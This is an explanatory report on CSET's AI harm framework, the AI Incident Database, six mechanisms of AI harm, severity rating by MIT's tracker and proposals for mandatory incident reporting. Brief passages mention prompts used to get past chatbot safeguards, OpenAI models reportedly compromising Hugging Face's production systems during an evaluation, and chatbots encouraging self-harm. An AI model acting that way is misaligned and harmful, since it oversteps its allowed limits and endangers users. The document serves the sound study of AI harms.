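# CSET's research on AI incident taxonomies and mandatory incident reporting

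## How CSET defines and classifies an AI harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. Since 2021 its researchers have worked on recording harm from artificial intelligence so that people can count and compare cases. They built a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories and definitions for sorting incidents, and applied it to entries in a public catalogue. They have also argued that the United States should make AI incident reporting mandatory.

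Three researchers wrote the main reports. Mia Hoffmann, a research fellow at CSET, and Heather Frase, a senior fellow who led its work on AI assessment, set out their classification, the CSET AI Harm Framework, in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023). Ren Bin Lee Dixon then joined Frase on two reports about reporting duties. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, and *AI Incidents* (2025) listed what a mandatory report should contain. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (October 2025) uses the incident data to examine how the use of AI leads to harm in practice. The definitions and recommendations in these reports are their authors' own, not official positions of the university.

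### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a non-profit collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. It opened to the public in November 2020 under the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and research groups (McGregor, 2021, *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*). The Responsible AI Collaborative, which exists to maintain the database, now runs it. Anyone can submit a report, and the Collaborative's editors also look for cases. They work from public documents, mostly news articles, so the collection leans towards harms that reach the English-language press.

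In the AI Incident Database (AIID), a "report" is a source document, such as an article or a court filing. An "incident" is the editors' short account of one event, and it may have many reports attached. In June 2023, when Hoffmann and Frase were writing, the AIID held more than 2,500 reports on over 540 incidents. By the end of July 2026, the numbering had reached Incident 1618, and in *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 additions since the start of May. Very few people do much of this work. The AIID leaderboard credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents.

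*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part, and stresses that the database does not rule on whether the allegations are true. CSET applies its own definition of AI harm to the incidents that the database's editors have already selected. Some of those incidents fall outside CSET's definition, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page.

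CSET has close ties to the database. The Collaborative's AI Incident Database site lists Frase, who now heads Veraitech, as a voting member of its board. It also lists Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, as an emeritus member, a position with no governance role. Hoffmann and Frase thank the Collaborative's staff for their support, which presumably helped the annotators. These ties also mean that CSET does not judge the database's usefulness as an outsider.

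Hoffmann and Frase explain the need for a second layer of classification by pointing to a rival catalogue, the AIAAIC repository, which covers incidents and controversies around AI, algorithms and automation. Both collections show a steep rise in incidents, but their totals differ substantially, probably because the two teams understand harm and gather cases differently. Without written definitions, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from actual differences in the incidents and how much from the rules for including them.

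### Four elements of an AI harm

Hoffmann and Frase developed their framework after a year of annotating about 100 AIID incidents, which involved reading the reports on each incident and recording its features in set fields. They also consulted bodies such as the OECD and the US standards agency NIST. They deliberately left the framework incomplete so that it could work with any source of incidents, and whoever adopts it has to fill in some of the definitions. Under their framework, an AI harm requires all four of the following.

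1. An entity, which may be a person, a group, a company, a place, a product, a government agency or the natural environment.
2. A harm event or a harm issue, meaning harm that the entity definitely experienced or harm that could reasonably have occurred.
3. A direct link between that harm and the behaviour of the AI.
4. An AI system.

The framework doesn't define AI, because no agreed definition exists and the academic ones depend on technical details that news reports seldom give. For the AIID, Hoffmann and Frase defined AI as the capability of machines to learn and to perform functions that typically need human intelligence. This definition includes machine learning and other contemporary techniques but excludes statistical formulas, rule-based programs and traditional automation.

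The exclusion rules out one of their own examples. A 2019 study in the Mass General Brigham health system found that a popular equation for estimating kidney function contained a multiplier for race, which understated the risk to African-American patients. Doctors had used the equation for decades, and it probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. The equation caused real harm, but it is not an AI system, so the case is not an AI harm. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, account for the largest death toll in the 2023 report, but they may not qualify either. Hoffmann and Frase cite them as tangible harm in which an "algorithmic system" was implicated, which is a looser description than the definition of AI they adopted for the database.

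A harm is directly linked to an AI system only if it would not have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently. The AI need not be the only cause. Hoffmann and Frase do not count the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi as an AI harm. The train ran on AI, but it hit a wall because staff had failed to deploy the brakes after a maintenance check. They do count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the person too late.

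The counterfactual test alone does not settle the Delhi case, because a human driver might have noticed the missing brakes and prevented the crash. The glossary of the 2023 report also requires that the AI's own functionality be connected to the harm, so being part of a system that caused harm is not enough. The Delhi case does not meet this condition because nothing the train's AI did or failed to do led to the crash.

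An AI harm does not require a malfunction. People can make mistakes in operating a working system or use it to do harm. Hoffmann and Frase count deepfake pornography, for example, as an AI harm through misuse. A system can also perform exactly as its designers intended and still hurt the people subject to its decisions.

### Tangible and intangible harm

The framework next divides harm into tangible and intangible types. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe it and later verify with certainty whether it took place. The suggested categories cover injury and death, financial loss, and physical damage to property, infrastructure or the natural environment. Intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly, even when its causes and effects are visible. Its suggested categories are detrimental content, bias and differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm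 to democratic norms, and infringement of privacy. Users may add others, such as psychological or reputational harm, and each type has an "other" category for harms that do not fit elsewhere.

Hoffmann and Frase explain the difference with a child who watches a violent video on YouTube. An onlooker can see the video and the child crying, but the harm itself, unlike a broken arm, is not visible. It might have occurred even if the child had not cried or nobody else had been in the room.

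Each harm is either tangible or intangible, but a single incident can include several harms. Using a risk model to detect welfare fraud, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on child care benefits. The resulting debts were a tangible financial loss. The model also treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor, and the authority disproportionately accused immigrant families. This differential treatment was an intangible harm. One type of harm can also lead to the other, as when psychological harm results in medical bills.

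CSET separates tangible from intangible harm largely because its annotators disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. They identified death more consistently than any other harm. Hoffmann and Frase attribute this to differences in background and values. Their example is a Scottish football club that installed an AI-powered camera to follow the ball. During a match in October 2020, the camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, and the broadcast missed the play. Some readers will consider this an inconvenience, while others will see emotional distress to the referee or the fans. More facts about the match would not settle the disagreement, because it is over what counts as harm. The 2023 report gives no rate of agreement between annotators, so it is hard to know how large the problem was.

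### Harm events, near misses and harm issues

A further distinction concerns how close the harm came. A harm event is a case in which harm definitely occurred. A harm issue is a case in which it did not occur but reasonably could have, and this is the framework's widest category of potential harm. It includes weaknesses that developers already know about. Snow and bad weather degrade the sensor data and the model outputs of autonomous vehicles, for instance, and that is a harm issue whether or not a car has crashed. For the AIID, Hoffmann and Frase marked off the near miss as a separate level: harm would have occurred but for luck or an atypical intervention. (The 2025 reporting proposal draws this boundary differently.)

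Their worked example involves a self-driving car whose AI fails to detect a red light when the sun strikes it at a certain angle.

- The car runs the light and injures a pedestrian. This is a harm event.
- The car runs the light, and the pedestrian escapes only by jumping out of the way at the last second. This is a near miss.
- The car runs the light at an empty junction. Nobody was in danger, but the failure could plausibly cause harm on another day, so this is a harm issue and nothing more.

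The defect is the same in all three cases, and an engineer could learn as much about it from the empty junction as from the collision, but only the collision is sure to get news coverage. Hoffmann and Frase cite a real example of the middle case, in which an Uber in self-driving mode ran a red light in 2016 and nearly hit another car.

The database's editors use similar terms but define them differently. Atherton and McGregor count a near harm as an incident and reserve "issue" for hazards without a qualifying event. They also require that something independent of the system prevented the harm, so a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down does not usually qualify. Under their guidance, an unsafe manoeuvre by an automated vehicle ordinarily counts as an incident. The AIID could therefore list the run through the empty junction as an incident while CSET's annotators classified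 it as an issue.

### Fitting the framework to the database

Hoffmann and Frase treat their AIID taxonomy as one customised version of the framework. For tangible harm, they kept the suggested categories and set a low threshold, so scraped skin counts as an injury. They also apply the full set of levels to tangible harm, from event to near miss to issue, where the harm is less imminent.

The taxonomy treats intangible harm more simply, recording three kinds "of special interest": detrimental content such as misinformation and hate speech, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to civil liberties, civil rights, human rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these because they appeared fairly often in the AIID, policymakers cared about them, and annotators could assess them with reasonable certainty. Privacy violations and psychological harm did not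 get separate categories. The taxonomy also doesn't separate events from issues for intangible harm. After examining many incidents, Hoffmann and Frase concluded that the line between the two is inherently blurred for this kind of harm and that the AIID's reports often lack the detail to draw it. Readers therefore can't tell from the intangible-harm label alone whether the harm happened or was only a risk.

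The taxonomy also sets two standards for identifying the harmed entity. A tangible harm must have a specific victim who could in principle be identified, such as a misdiagnosed hospital patient, while an intangible harm requires only a group that can be characterised. For example, Google's advertising system showed ads for criminal-record checks at significantly higher rates on searches for names that suggested a Black person. The harmed group is clear, although nobody could list its members.

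Annotators worked through a long questionnaire, which the AI Incident Database reproduces on its *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page. The first eight questions covered the setting, such as whether the system could act on physical objects, whether it was already on sale or in use, and whether the event was a test. The annotator then judged whether tangible harm had occurred and how imminent it was, without considering the role of AI. Next, the annotator recorded whether the technology was AI, whether it was directly linked to the outcome, and whether there was an identifiable victim, and used all of these answers to assign a level of AI tangible harm. A parallel set of questions covered intangible harm, where annotators could mark discrimination only on clear evidence, not on expectation alone.

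Annotators could answer "maybe" to many of the questions, and the questionnaire's wording on causation was softer than the framework's. They could answer yes if the harm "may not have occurred" had the technology acted differently, whereas the framework's wording is "would not". Read literally, the questionnaire therefore includes some cases that the framework's definition excludes.

Two CSET annotators independently classified every incident. Colleagues then reviewed the annotations, and the team checked a random selection before publication. The database's pages still carry a warning that mistakes happen and a request for corrections.

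### Two editions, and the end of annotation

Hoffmann and Frase describe the second edition of CSET's scheme. The first, released in 2021, covered 100 annotated incidents. The AI Incident Database's *La première taxonomie des incidents d'IA* credits it to Zachary Arnold, Sean McGregor, Helen Toner, Alex Friedland, Alexandru Musca and a rotating group of Georgetown students. It included an overall severity rating, which the second edition lacks, and a field for whether each incident had caused harm or narrowly avoided it. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 41 cases of harm, 15 near misses and 44 marked "unclear/unknown". The high share of unclear cases probably explains why the second edition defines levels of imminence in such detail, and why it does not apply them to intangible harm.

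Sources disagree on how many incidents the second edition covers. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which Frase co-wrote, counted 214 incidents with CSET classifications in the AIID, where a reader could look them up. CSET's October 2025 report gives "more than 200". The project's public repository, which CSET opened in 2023 and has updated since, gives "nearly 300" for June 2022 to June 2024. None of them explains the difference. Perhaps the repository counts everything the annotators worked on and the paper counts only what the AIID displayed, but that is a guess.

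The repository also states that annotation has stopped, without giving a reason. Even by the highest count, CSET classified less than a fifth of the incident numbers that the AIID had issued by July 2026. The unclassified incidents include all the later ones, such as Incident 1604, in which OpenAI models reportedly compromised the production systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Other researchers have since used language models to classify incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses one to rate the incidents in the database under 13 categories of harm, ten of which derive from CSET's taxonomy.

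## What the classified incidents show

Hoffmann carried out the study behind CSET's October 2025 report in two stages. Hoffmann first traced the "chain of harm", the series of events between an AI system's deployment and the harm, in the more than 200 incidents that CSET had annotated, and grouped the recurring patterns into six "harm mechanisms". But CSET had not chosen these incidents at random, and the AIID had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore sorted a random sample of 200 incidents from the database by mechanism, to check that the six still fitted newer cases.

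Hoffmann does not say what result of the check would have led to adding or dropping a mechanism. Two people working independently made CSET's earlier annotations, but Hoffmann mentions no second annotator for this check, so another reader might have sorted the incidents differently.

### Six mechanisms of harm

Three of the mechanisms involve someone who intends harm. In harm by design, the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose. The AIID lists dozens of incidents involving apps that make fake nude images of real people, most of them women and girls. Hoffmann also includes military targeting systems, even where the law of armed conflict permits their use, because they are intended to cause harm.

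In AI misuse, the user intends harm but the developer does not. In 2023, for example, users of the online forum 4chan used a voice-cloning model made by ElevenLabs to produce hateful and violent recordings in the voices of celebrities.

In an attack on an AI system, an outsider makes the system leak data, misbehave or stop working. Most of the attacks in the AIID took place in experiments and caused no real-world harm. For example, researchers found that they could make a Tesla on Autopilot veer into the oncoming lane. Under the 2023 framework, such a demonstration would be a harm issue, not a harm event. Outside experiments, most attacks use prompts to get around a chatbot's safeguards, often so that the attacker can misuse the chatbot.

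The other three mechanisms are unintentional. One of them, AI failure, covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. In one case, Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would get under a Medicaid programme. The algorithm drastically cut the hours of many people whose health had not changed. A lawsuit eventually forced an inspection of the software, which revealed mistakes in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. These mistakes produced wrong results for more than 19% of beneficiaries.

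Human oversight fails when the people who are supposed to check an AI system's output do not catch or overrule its mistakes. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to look for cheating in an English test that immigrants to the UK had to pass. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, but the reviewers still rejected more than half of the flagged tests and marked the rest as questionable. The UK government then cancelled thousands of visas and began deporting people. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably trusted the machine too much and anchored their judgements on its answer.

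Integration harm occurs when a working system is used in an unsuitable setting. In 2016, Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, which detects the sound of gunfire. A 2024 evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. This left officers with less time for emergency calls, so they arrived later and were less likely to make an arrest.

Hoffmann concludes from this variety that no single remedy will work. That conclusion does not depend on statistics, because the cases show that the causes differ. Better security can reduce misuse and attacks, but it would not have helped people waiting for the police in Chicago. Safeguards inside a model also have a drawback, since a filter that blocks phishing emails will probably block some ordinary emails too. For integration harm, Hoffmann recommends assessing the likely effects on everyone involved before deployment.

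### What the counts mean

AI failure was the most common mechanism in the random sample, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an existing model or built one to do harm. News reports often don't identify the system behind a deepfake or a piece of malware. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), published in *TIME*, reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. This missing information matters for policy because misuse of an existing model calls for measures aimed at users, while building a model to do harm calls for measures aimed at developers.

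The counts for the six mechanisms add up to more than 200 because an incident can involve more than one. In the English-test case, for example, the software flagged almost everybody and the staff then failed to correct it. AI failure played a part in 89 incidents, including some that also had other causes. Because the sample was random, it gives a fair estimate for the whole database of about 45%, plus or minus roughly seven percentage points.

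Hoffmann also finds that most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the AI Incident Tracker, classifies about half of the incidents in the same database as intentional. Part of the difference may arise because Hoffmann assumed that harm was unintentional where the evidence was unclear. The intentional share also rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Its *Risk Classification Overview* attributes 57% of the incidents from 2025 to malicious actors, mostly in fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. A policymaker who relied on Hoffmann's sample alone could underestimate how much of the recent growth in incidents comes from deliberate harm.

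### Does harm depend on capability?

Hoffmann claims that, to date, the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Many policies single out advanced AI, often by the amount of computing power used to train it. Hoffmann argues that these policies neglect the harm done by simpler systems.

The report words this claim in three ways. It describes the correlation as weak in the summary, says in the discussion that a system's tendency to do harm is "not always tied to its capabilities", and concludes that capability as measured by computing power is an inadequate predictor of harm. The evidence clearly supports the version in the discussion. Neither the Arkansas algorithm nor ShotSpotter is a powerful general-purpose model, but both had serious effects on people's lives. Rules that covered only the most advanced models would not have protected those people.

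Some of these examples may not count as AI by CSET's earlier standard. Hoffmann and Frase excluded rule-based programs and statistical formulas in 2023, and Hoffmann does not explain whether the Arkansas algorithm was more than one of these. The harm is no less real, but this uncertainty makes the case weaker evidence about AI capability.

The other two versions are statistical claims, and Hoffmann offers only examples for them. The report calculates no correlation and has no measure of each system's capability. Even with such a measure, the AIID alone would not be enough to test these claims, because it records only harms and near-harms and has no information on the many systems that caused neither. If 90 incidents involved simple systems and ten involved advanced ones, the simple systems might be more dangerous, or there might be far more of them in use.

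*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the amount of use can matter when interpreting incident counts. It examines conversations in which people in the US sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The AIID contained two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Based on surveys, web traffic and figures published by OpenAI, the paper estimates that the total number of such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations with a bad response therefore fell from about 60% to a third, even though recorded incidents rose sixfold.

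These are rough estimates that mostly extend OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimate only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell. Still, the example shows that the number of incidents and the rate of harm can move in opposite directions. It also suggests that better models can be safer in some respects. By the researchers' reading of OpenAI's data, the share of undesired responses in these conversations fell from about 60% to 8% as newer versions of ChatGPT's default model came out in 2025.

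Counting incidents also gives each one the same weight. The news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending, and found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The analysis covered more than 18,000 people, yet COMPAS counts as one incident in the AIID, the same as a report that the chatbot Grok spread a rumour about Donald Trump's dentures. Even a proper correlation between capability and the number of incidents would therefore provide little evidence of how capability relates to the amount of harm.

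Some evidence suggests that greater capability has led to more harm of certain kinds. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Systems for generating images, voices and video now account for around half of all reported incidents. Booth notes that deepfake incidents increased as the tools became more convincing and easier to get. Those two causes are hard to separate, since a convincing tool that few people could use would produce few incidents.

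Hoffmann's phrase "to date" is therefore an important qualification. Past incidents show that weak systems can cause harm, but they don't rule out more harm from stronger ones. Some harms require skills that earlier systems, such as ShotSpotter, lacked. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic said it had intercepted a large-scale cyberattack that used its coding assistant, Claude Code.

### What the database misses

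Random sampling addressed bias in CSET's choice of incidents, but not bias in the database itself. The AIID depends on journalism, so Hoffmann expects it to overrepresent cases that grab attention or fit a current debate. Integration harm is probably underrepresented, because a badly designed work schedule is less newsworthy than a deepfake. The true share of AI failures could be well above or below the 45% in the sample.

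Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person willing to report it, and the report must be picked up for the database and accepted as within its scope. A fatal self-driving car crash will usually pass every filter, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may pass none, even if it affects far more people.

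The AIID also has few contributors. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. The OECD's rival monitor, which finds news stories automatically, listed 9,218 incidents when the AIID listed 1,460. The OECD's total includes many duplicates and general stories about trends, so it isn't necessarily more accurate. As with the AIAAIC repository, much of the gap probably comes from differences in method.

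Other harms would be missing even with perfect reporting, because they do not happen as separate incidents. Hoffmann's examples are the energy AI consumes, the damage to education from relying on AI too much, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Researchers have to study these with surveys and other data on whole populations. Hoffmann leaves them out of the study, so its six mechanisms describe only how AI incidents happen.

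### The missing severity scale

Only the first of CSET's two taxonomies rated severity. The AI Incident Database page for that taxonomy shows that annotators rated 46 of 100 incidents as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate and six as severe, with 16 unclear. That leaves at most one for the top level, "critical", which covered events that killed or nearly killed many people, or seriously disrupted society on a national or global scale. The scale combined actual harm with near misses, so an incident could count as severe even if nobody got hurt.

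Hoffmann and Frase promised measures of severity and spread in 2023. In January 2025, Dixon and Frase listed factors that a severity scale should take into account but again deferred the scale itself, and the October 2025 report has no scale either. As a result, CSET's current classification can show that an incident involved physical injury but not whether it bruised one person or caused mass casualties.

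MIT's AI Incident Tracker has tried to fill this gap by adding a severity scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") to categories based on CSET's. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version. A language model first read the reports, summarised the incident and identified the types of harm. In a second request, the model rated the severity of each type using only the structured information about the harm, because commentary in the news reports had led to mistakes. It also wrote a short justification for every rating so that people could trace its errors.

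Mylius does not treat the levels as equivalent across categories. A 4 for privacy and a 4 for physical harm are not equally bad, so scores from different categories should not be added together. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few differed by much more. That figure comes from April 2025, when the scale ran from 0 to 10. AI Incident Tracker's *June 2025 Update* (2025) introduced the five-point scale and reclassified every incident, so the old error rate may no longer apply.

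### Few incidents at the top

The most recent figures come from an export of the tracker dated 10 June 2026, with 1,498 incidents. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, report that 1,166 of them (78%) had the lowest rating for direct financial harm and ten (less than 1%) had the highest. They do not publish the full distribution for each category, but their summary scores show that ratings for malicious content tended to be higher, while those for infrastructure and environmental damage were almost all at the lowest level.

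In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so many of the 1,166 incidents rated negligible for financial harm probably involved no money at all. The figures therefore cannot be used to judge how serious financial harm usually is when it occurs.

Giudici and colleagues also calculate how unevenly incidents are spread across the five levels. Environmental harm ranks first on this measure because it has so few serious cases. By their formula, a category with every incident at level 1 would score about 0.462, and environmental harm scores 0.461. An older version of the tracker's *Harm Severity* page lists only one incident with direct environmental damage above negligible. The researchers suggest that the leading categories may deserve closer attention, but they warn against concluding that environmental harm is the most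 severe.

It is also unclear how bad an event must be to count as catastrophic. Giudici and colleagues include an example entry for a 2018 incident that harmed aeroplane passengers and crew, presumably the Boeing 737 Max crashes, which is rated 4 for direct physical harm. If that is the right incident, either the top level starts above 346 deaths or the model rated the crashes too low.

The tracker also estimates how many people each incident affected, which partly provides the measure of spread that CSET had promised. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Number of People Affected* reports a sharp increase in 2024 in high-severity incidents that exposed more than a million people to risk. But exposure is a much broader category than harm, since a fake video on a large social network can reach a million people without hurting most of them.

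### How reliable are the ratings?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents and rated the severity of ten types of harm in each, for a total of 100 ratings per reviewer. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a consensus, which the study used as the benchmark for the models.

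The reviewers did not agree very well. For severity, their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31, which counts as only "fair". This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The score may be partly a statistical effect, since kappa can be low when nearly all the ratings fall at one level. But the low score also fits CSET's experience that people who read the same reports often disagree about harm.

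Several models agreed with the consensus on severity at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did best across the study's five classifications. Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent, giving the same answer 94% of the time when researchers repeated a task, compared with 69% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that language models can classify incidents about as reliably as people can. This is a low standard for severity, because the two reviewers' agreement on it was low.

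The models had more trouble with a classification based on the EU AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight did worse than chance. The researchers rewrote the instructions until Opus 4.6 matched the human standard, but they tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them. They plan a larger study with separate test cases. Those cases should include some very severe incidents, because the researchers chose the pilot's ten by type of risk, not by severity. With so few catastrophic ratings in the tracker, the pilot may not have tested the top of the scale at all.

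## What CSET's mandatory reporting regime would collect

News reports rarely reveal how an AI system works, which safeguards it had or how many people it affected. The companies that build and run the system are more likely to know. In March 2024, Dixon and Frase proposed legally requiring these companies to report certain incidents to an independent outside body, such as a government agency. They would add voluntary and citizen reporting to catch incidents that mandatory reporting misses, and they call the combination hybrid reporting.

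### Three channels and one standard

Frase and Dixon's 2023 explainer, *AI Incident Collection*, compares what the three channels catch and miss. Mandatory reporting gives the most consistent data, and a report may include a root-cause analysis. But lawmakers need time to pass a rule, regulators have to enforce it, and small companies may struggle with the paperwork. Unforeseen harms may also fall outside the rule.

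Voluntary reporting is more flexible and less of a burden, but companies can choose not to report incidents or leave out details that make them look bad, so the data may misrepresent trends. Citizen reports come from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. They are useful for spotting new kinds of harm, but the people who file them seldom know what went wrong inside the system, and interest tends to fade when news coverage does. The AIID and the AIAAIC repository both depend on citizen reports.

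Frase and Dixon use US banking to show why fixed rules are not enough. Banks must file a standard report on any transaction of more than $10,000, and criminals found ways to move money without triggering one. The law later added the Suspicious Activity Report, which has room for free text. Banks can file it on anything they find suspicious. These reports are harder to analyse but much better at revealing new kinds of crime.

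Dixon and Frase also want one authoritative body to set minimum requirements, which agencies could adapt to their own sectors. They cite hospital reporting as a warning. More than half the states based their reporting rules on the same national list of serious events, but some edited the list and others wrote their own. As a result, the states' data are difficult to combine into national figures.

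They consider US cybersecurity a better model, because recent rules specify what companies must report and how quickly. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, view the same sector less favourably, counting 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Each rule may be clear, but a company can face several at once, which is another argument for a common standard.

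### Does compulsion bring in more reports?

The main evidence for a legal duty to report comes from New York. Hospitals there reported 11,028 adverse events to the state's mandatory system between 1998 and 2003. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from the state through its voluntary national system over a similar period. Dixon and Frase take these figures from Flink and colleagues (2005), *Lessons Learned from the Evolution of Mandatory Adverse Event Reporting Systems*.

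The gap is very large, but the two systems defined reportable events differently. The Joint Commission collects "sentinel events", which cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. New York's list was much longer. The state health department's newsletter on NYPORTS, the mandatory system, lists 28,706 records for 2001 alone. Of these, 35% concerned unplanned operations or returns to the operating room. The 11,028 figure must therefore leave out most of what hospitals reported. If it covers only the more serious events, the comparison is fairer than it looks, but Dixon and Frase do not explain what it includes.

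The legal duty did not lead to complete reporting either. According to *Using administrative data to improve compliance with mandatory state event reporting* (2002), reporting rates in the system's first full year varied widely for reasons unrelated to hospital or patient type. In 2001, the state ordered hospitals to search two years of records for events they had missed and let them submit these without penalty.

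Reporting rates still differed widely between hospitals. The New York City Comptroller (2009) found that one small hospital had reported 111.3 events per 10,000 discharges in 2006, while another of similar size in the same borough had reported 6.0. The state very rarely fined hospitals for failing to report. A health department official told the Comptroller's staff that high rates reflected good reporting rather than bad hospitals. Regulators would need to account for differences in reporting when comparing AI companies.

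Dixon and Frase also credit New York's data with making surgery safer. The state used the data to write new protocols in 2001, and operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. But the state's newsletter lists 18 such cases for 2002, and its yearly counts ranged from 16 to 35 between 1998 and 2002. A drop of eight is weak evidence that surgery became safer when the numbers are this small and the reporting is this uneven.

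The other comparison comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. It investigated 42 crashes between 2016 and 2021 that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021, it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes. Dixon and Frase say it recorded 522 from July 2021 to May 2023, but they cite agency reports from June 2022, so the period probably ended in May 2022. If so, the increase was faster than they suggest.

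The order surely accounts for some of that increase, but the figures cannot show how much. The 42 cases are investigations, while the 522 are reports, some of which involve vehicles with more advanced automation than driver assistance. These technologies were also becoming more common. NHTSA does not adjust the data for the number of vehicles or the distance they travel, because only the manufacturers have that information. In its summary of the driver-assistance data, NHTSA adds that manufacturers may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them, and that it receives better data on some vehicles than others because their recording equipment differs.

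### The nine components

In January 2025, CSET published Dixon and Frase's template for a mandatory incident report. They had compared existing AI databases and frameworks with reporting systems in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. The AI databases contained little technical detail and few measures of severity. The other sectors kept better records of near misses and of the safeguards in place at the time, so the template also includes both.

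The template's nine components include seven types of harm, which Dixon and Frase took from the OECD. They used these instead of CSET's own division into tangible and intangible harm because they thought more descriptive categories would make reports easier to combine and analyse. The template also has seven severity factors, but no scale for turning them into a rating. One factor, remediability, is whether victims can return to a situation at least as good as before. Another, optionality, is whether people could challenge, correct or opt out of the system's output.

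Companies would submit technical information in standard documents about the system, the model and the training data. Dixon and Frase compare these documents to nutrition labels. Outsiders often cannot get such information at present.

One of CSET's own examples shows how much of an incident report can be completed from public sources. On 22 May 2023, a Twitter account posing as a Bloomberg news feed posted a picture of black smoke near the Pentagon. Michigan Public (2023) reported that officials quickly denied there had been an explosion and that experts said AI had probably generated the image. Global Village Space's *Fake Pentagon blast pic triggers stock market drop* (2023) reported that the market fell 0.26% before recovering. The table combines these accounts with the AI Incident Database's *Incident 543*, which lists 17 reports.

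| Component | What it covers | What public reports provide for Incident 543 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss | Incident |
| Type of harm | Physical, environmental, economic and financial, reputational, public interest, human and fundamental rights, psychological | A brief fall in the stock market and public confusion; losses to individual investors unknown |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors and other factors, such as misuse | A deliberate hoax; any weakness in the image generator unknown |
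| Severity factors | Remediability, level of severity, distribution, exposed population, duration, optionality, frequency | Short duration and a quick market recovery; number of people exposed unknown |
| Technical information | System card, model card, datasheet | Nothing, because the image generator is unknown |
| Context and circumstances | Purpose, sector, dates, location, reporter, existing safeguards and policies | Date and platform; the generator's safeguards unknown |
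| Entities and individuals | Companies and users involved, people affected | Investors and Twitter users among those affected; developer and creator unknown |
| Incident response | Steps to limit the harm or stop the system | Official denials; Twitter's plan to expand its crowd-sourced fact-checking |
| Ethical impact | An assessment based on UNESCO or OECD guidance | Nothing |

Most of the gaps concern the image generator, and a legal duty to report might not have filled them. The person behind the hoax had no reason to come forward, and the developer may never have known that its model produced the picture. Twitter could have reported how many people saw the post, but only if the law covered platforms as well as AI companies. It is also uncertain whether the image came from AI, and the template has no field for recording that uncertainty.

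The template would work better where the operator is easy to identify. In the Arkansas home-care case, for example, the state could have supplied the algorithm's documentation and the number of people affected without waiting for a lawsuit.

### Which events companies must report

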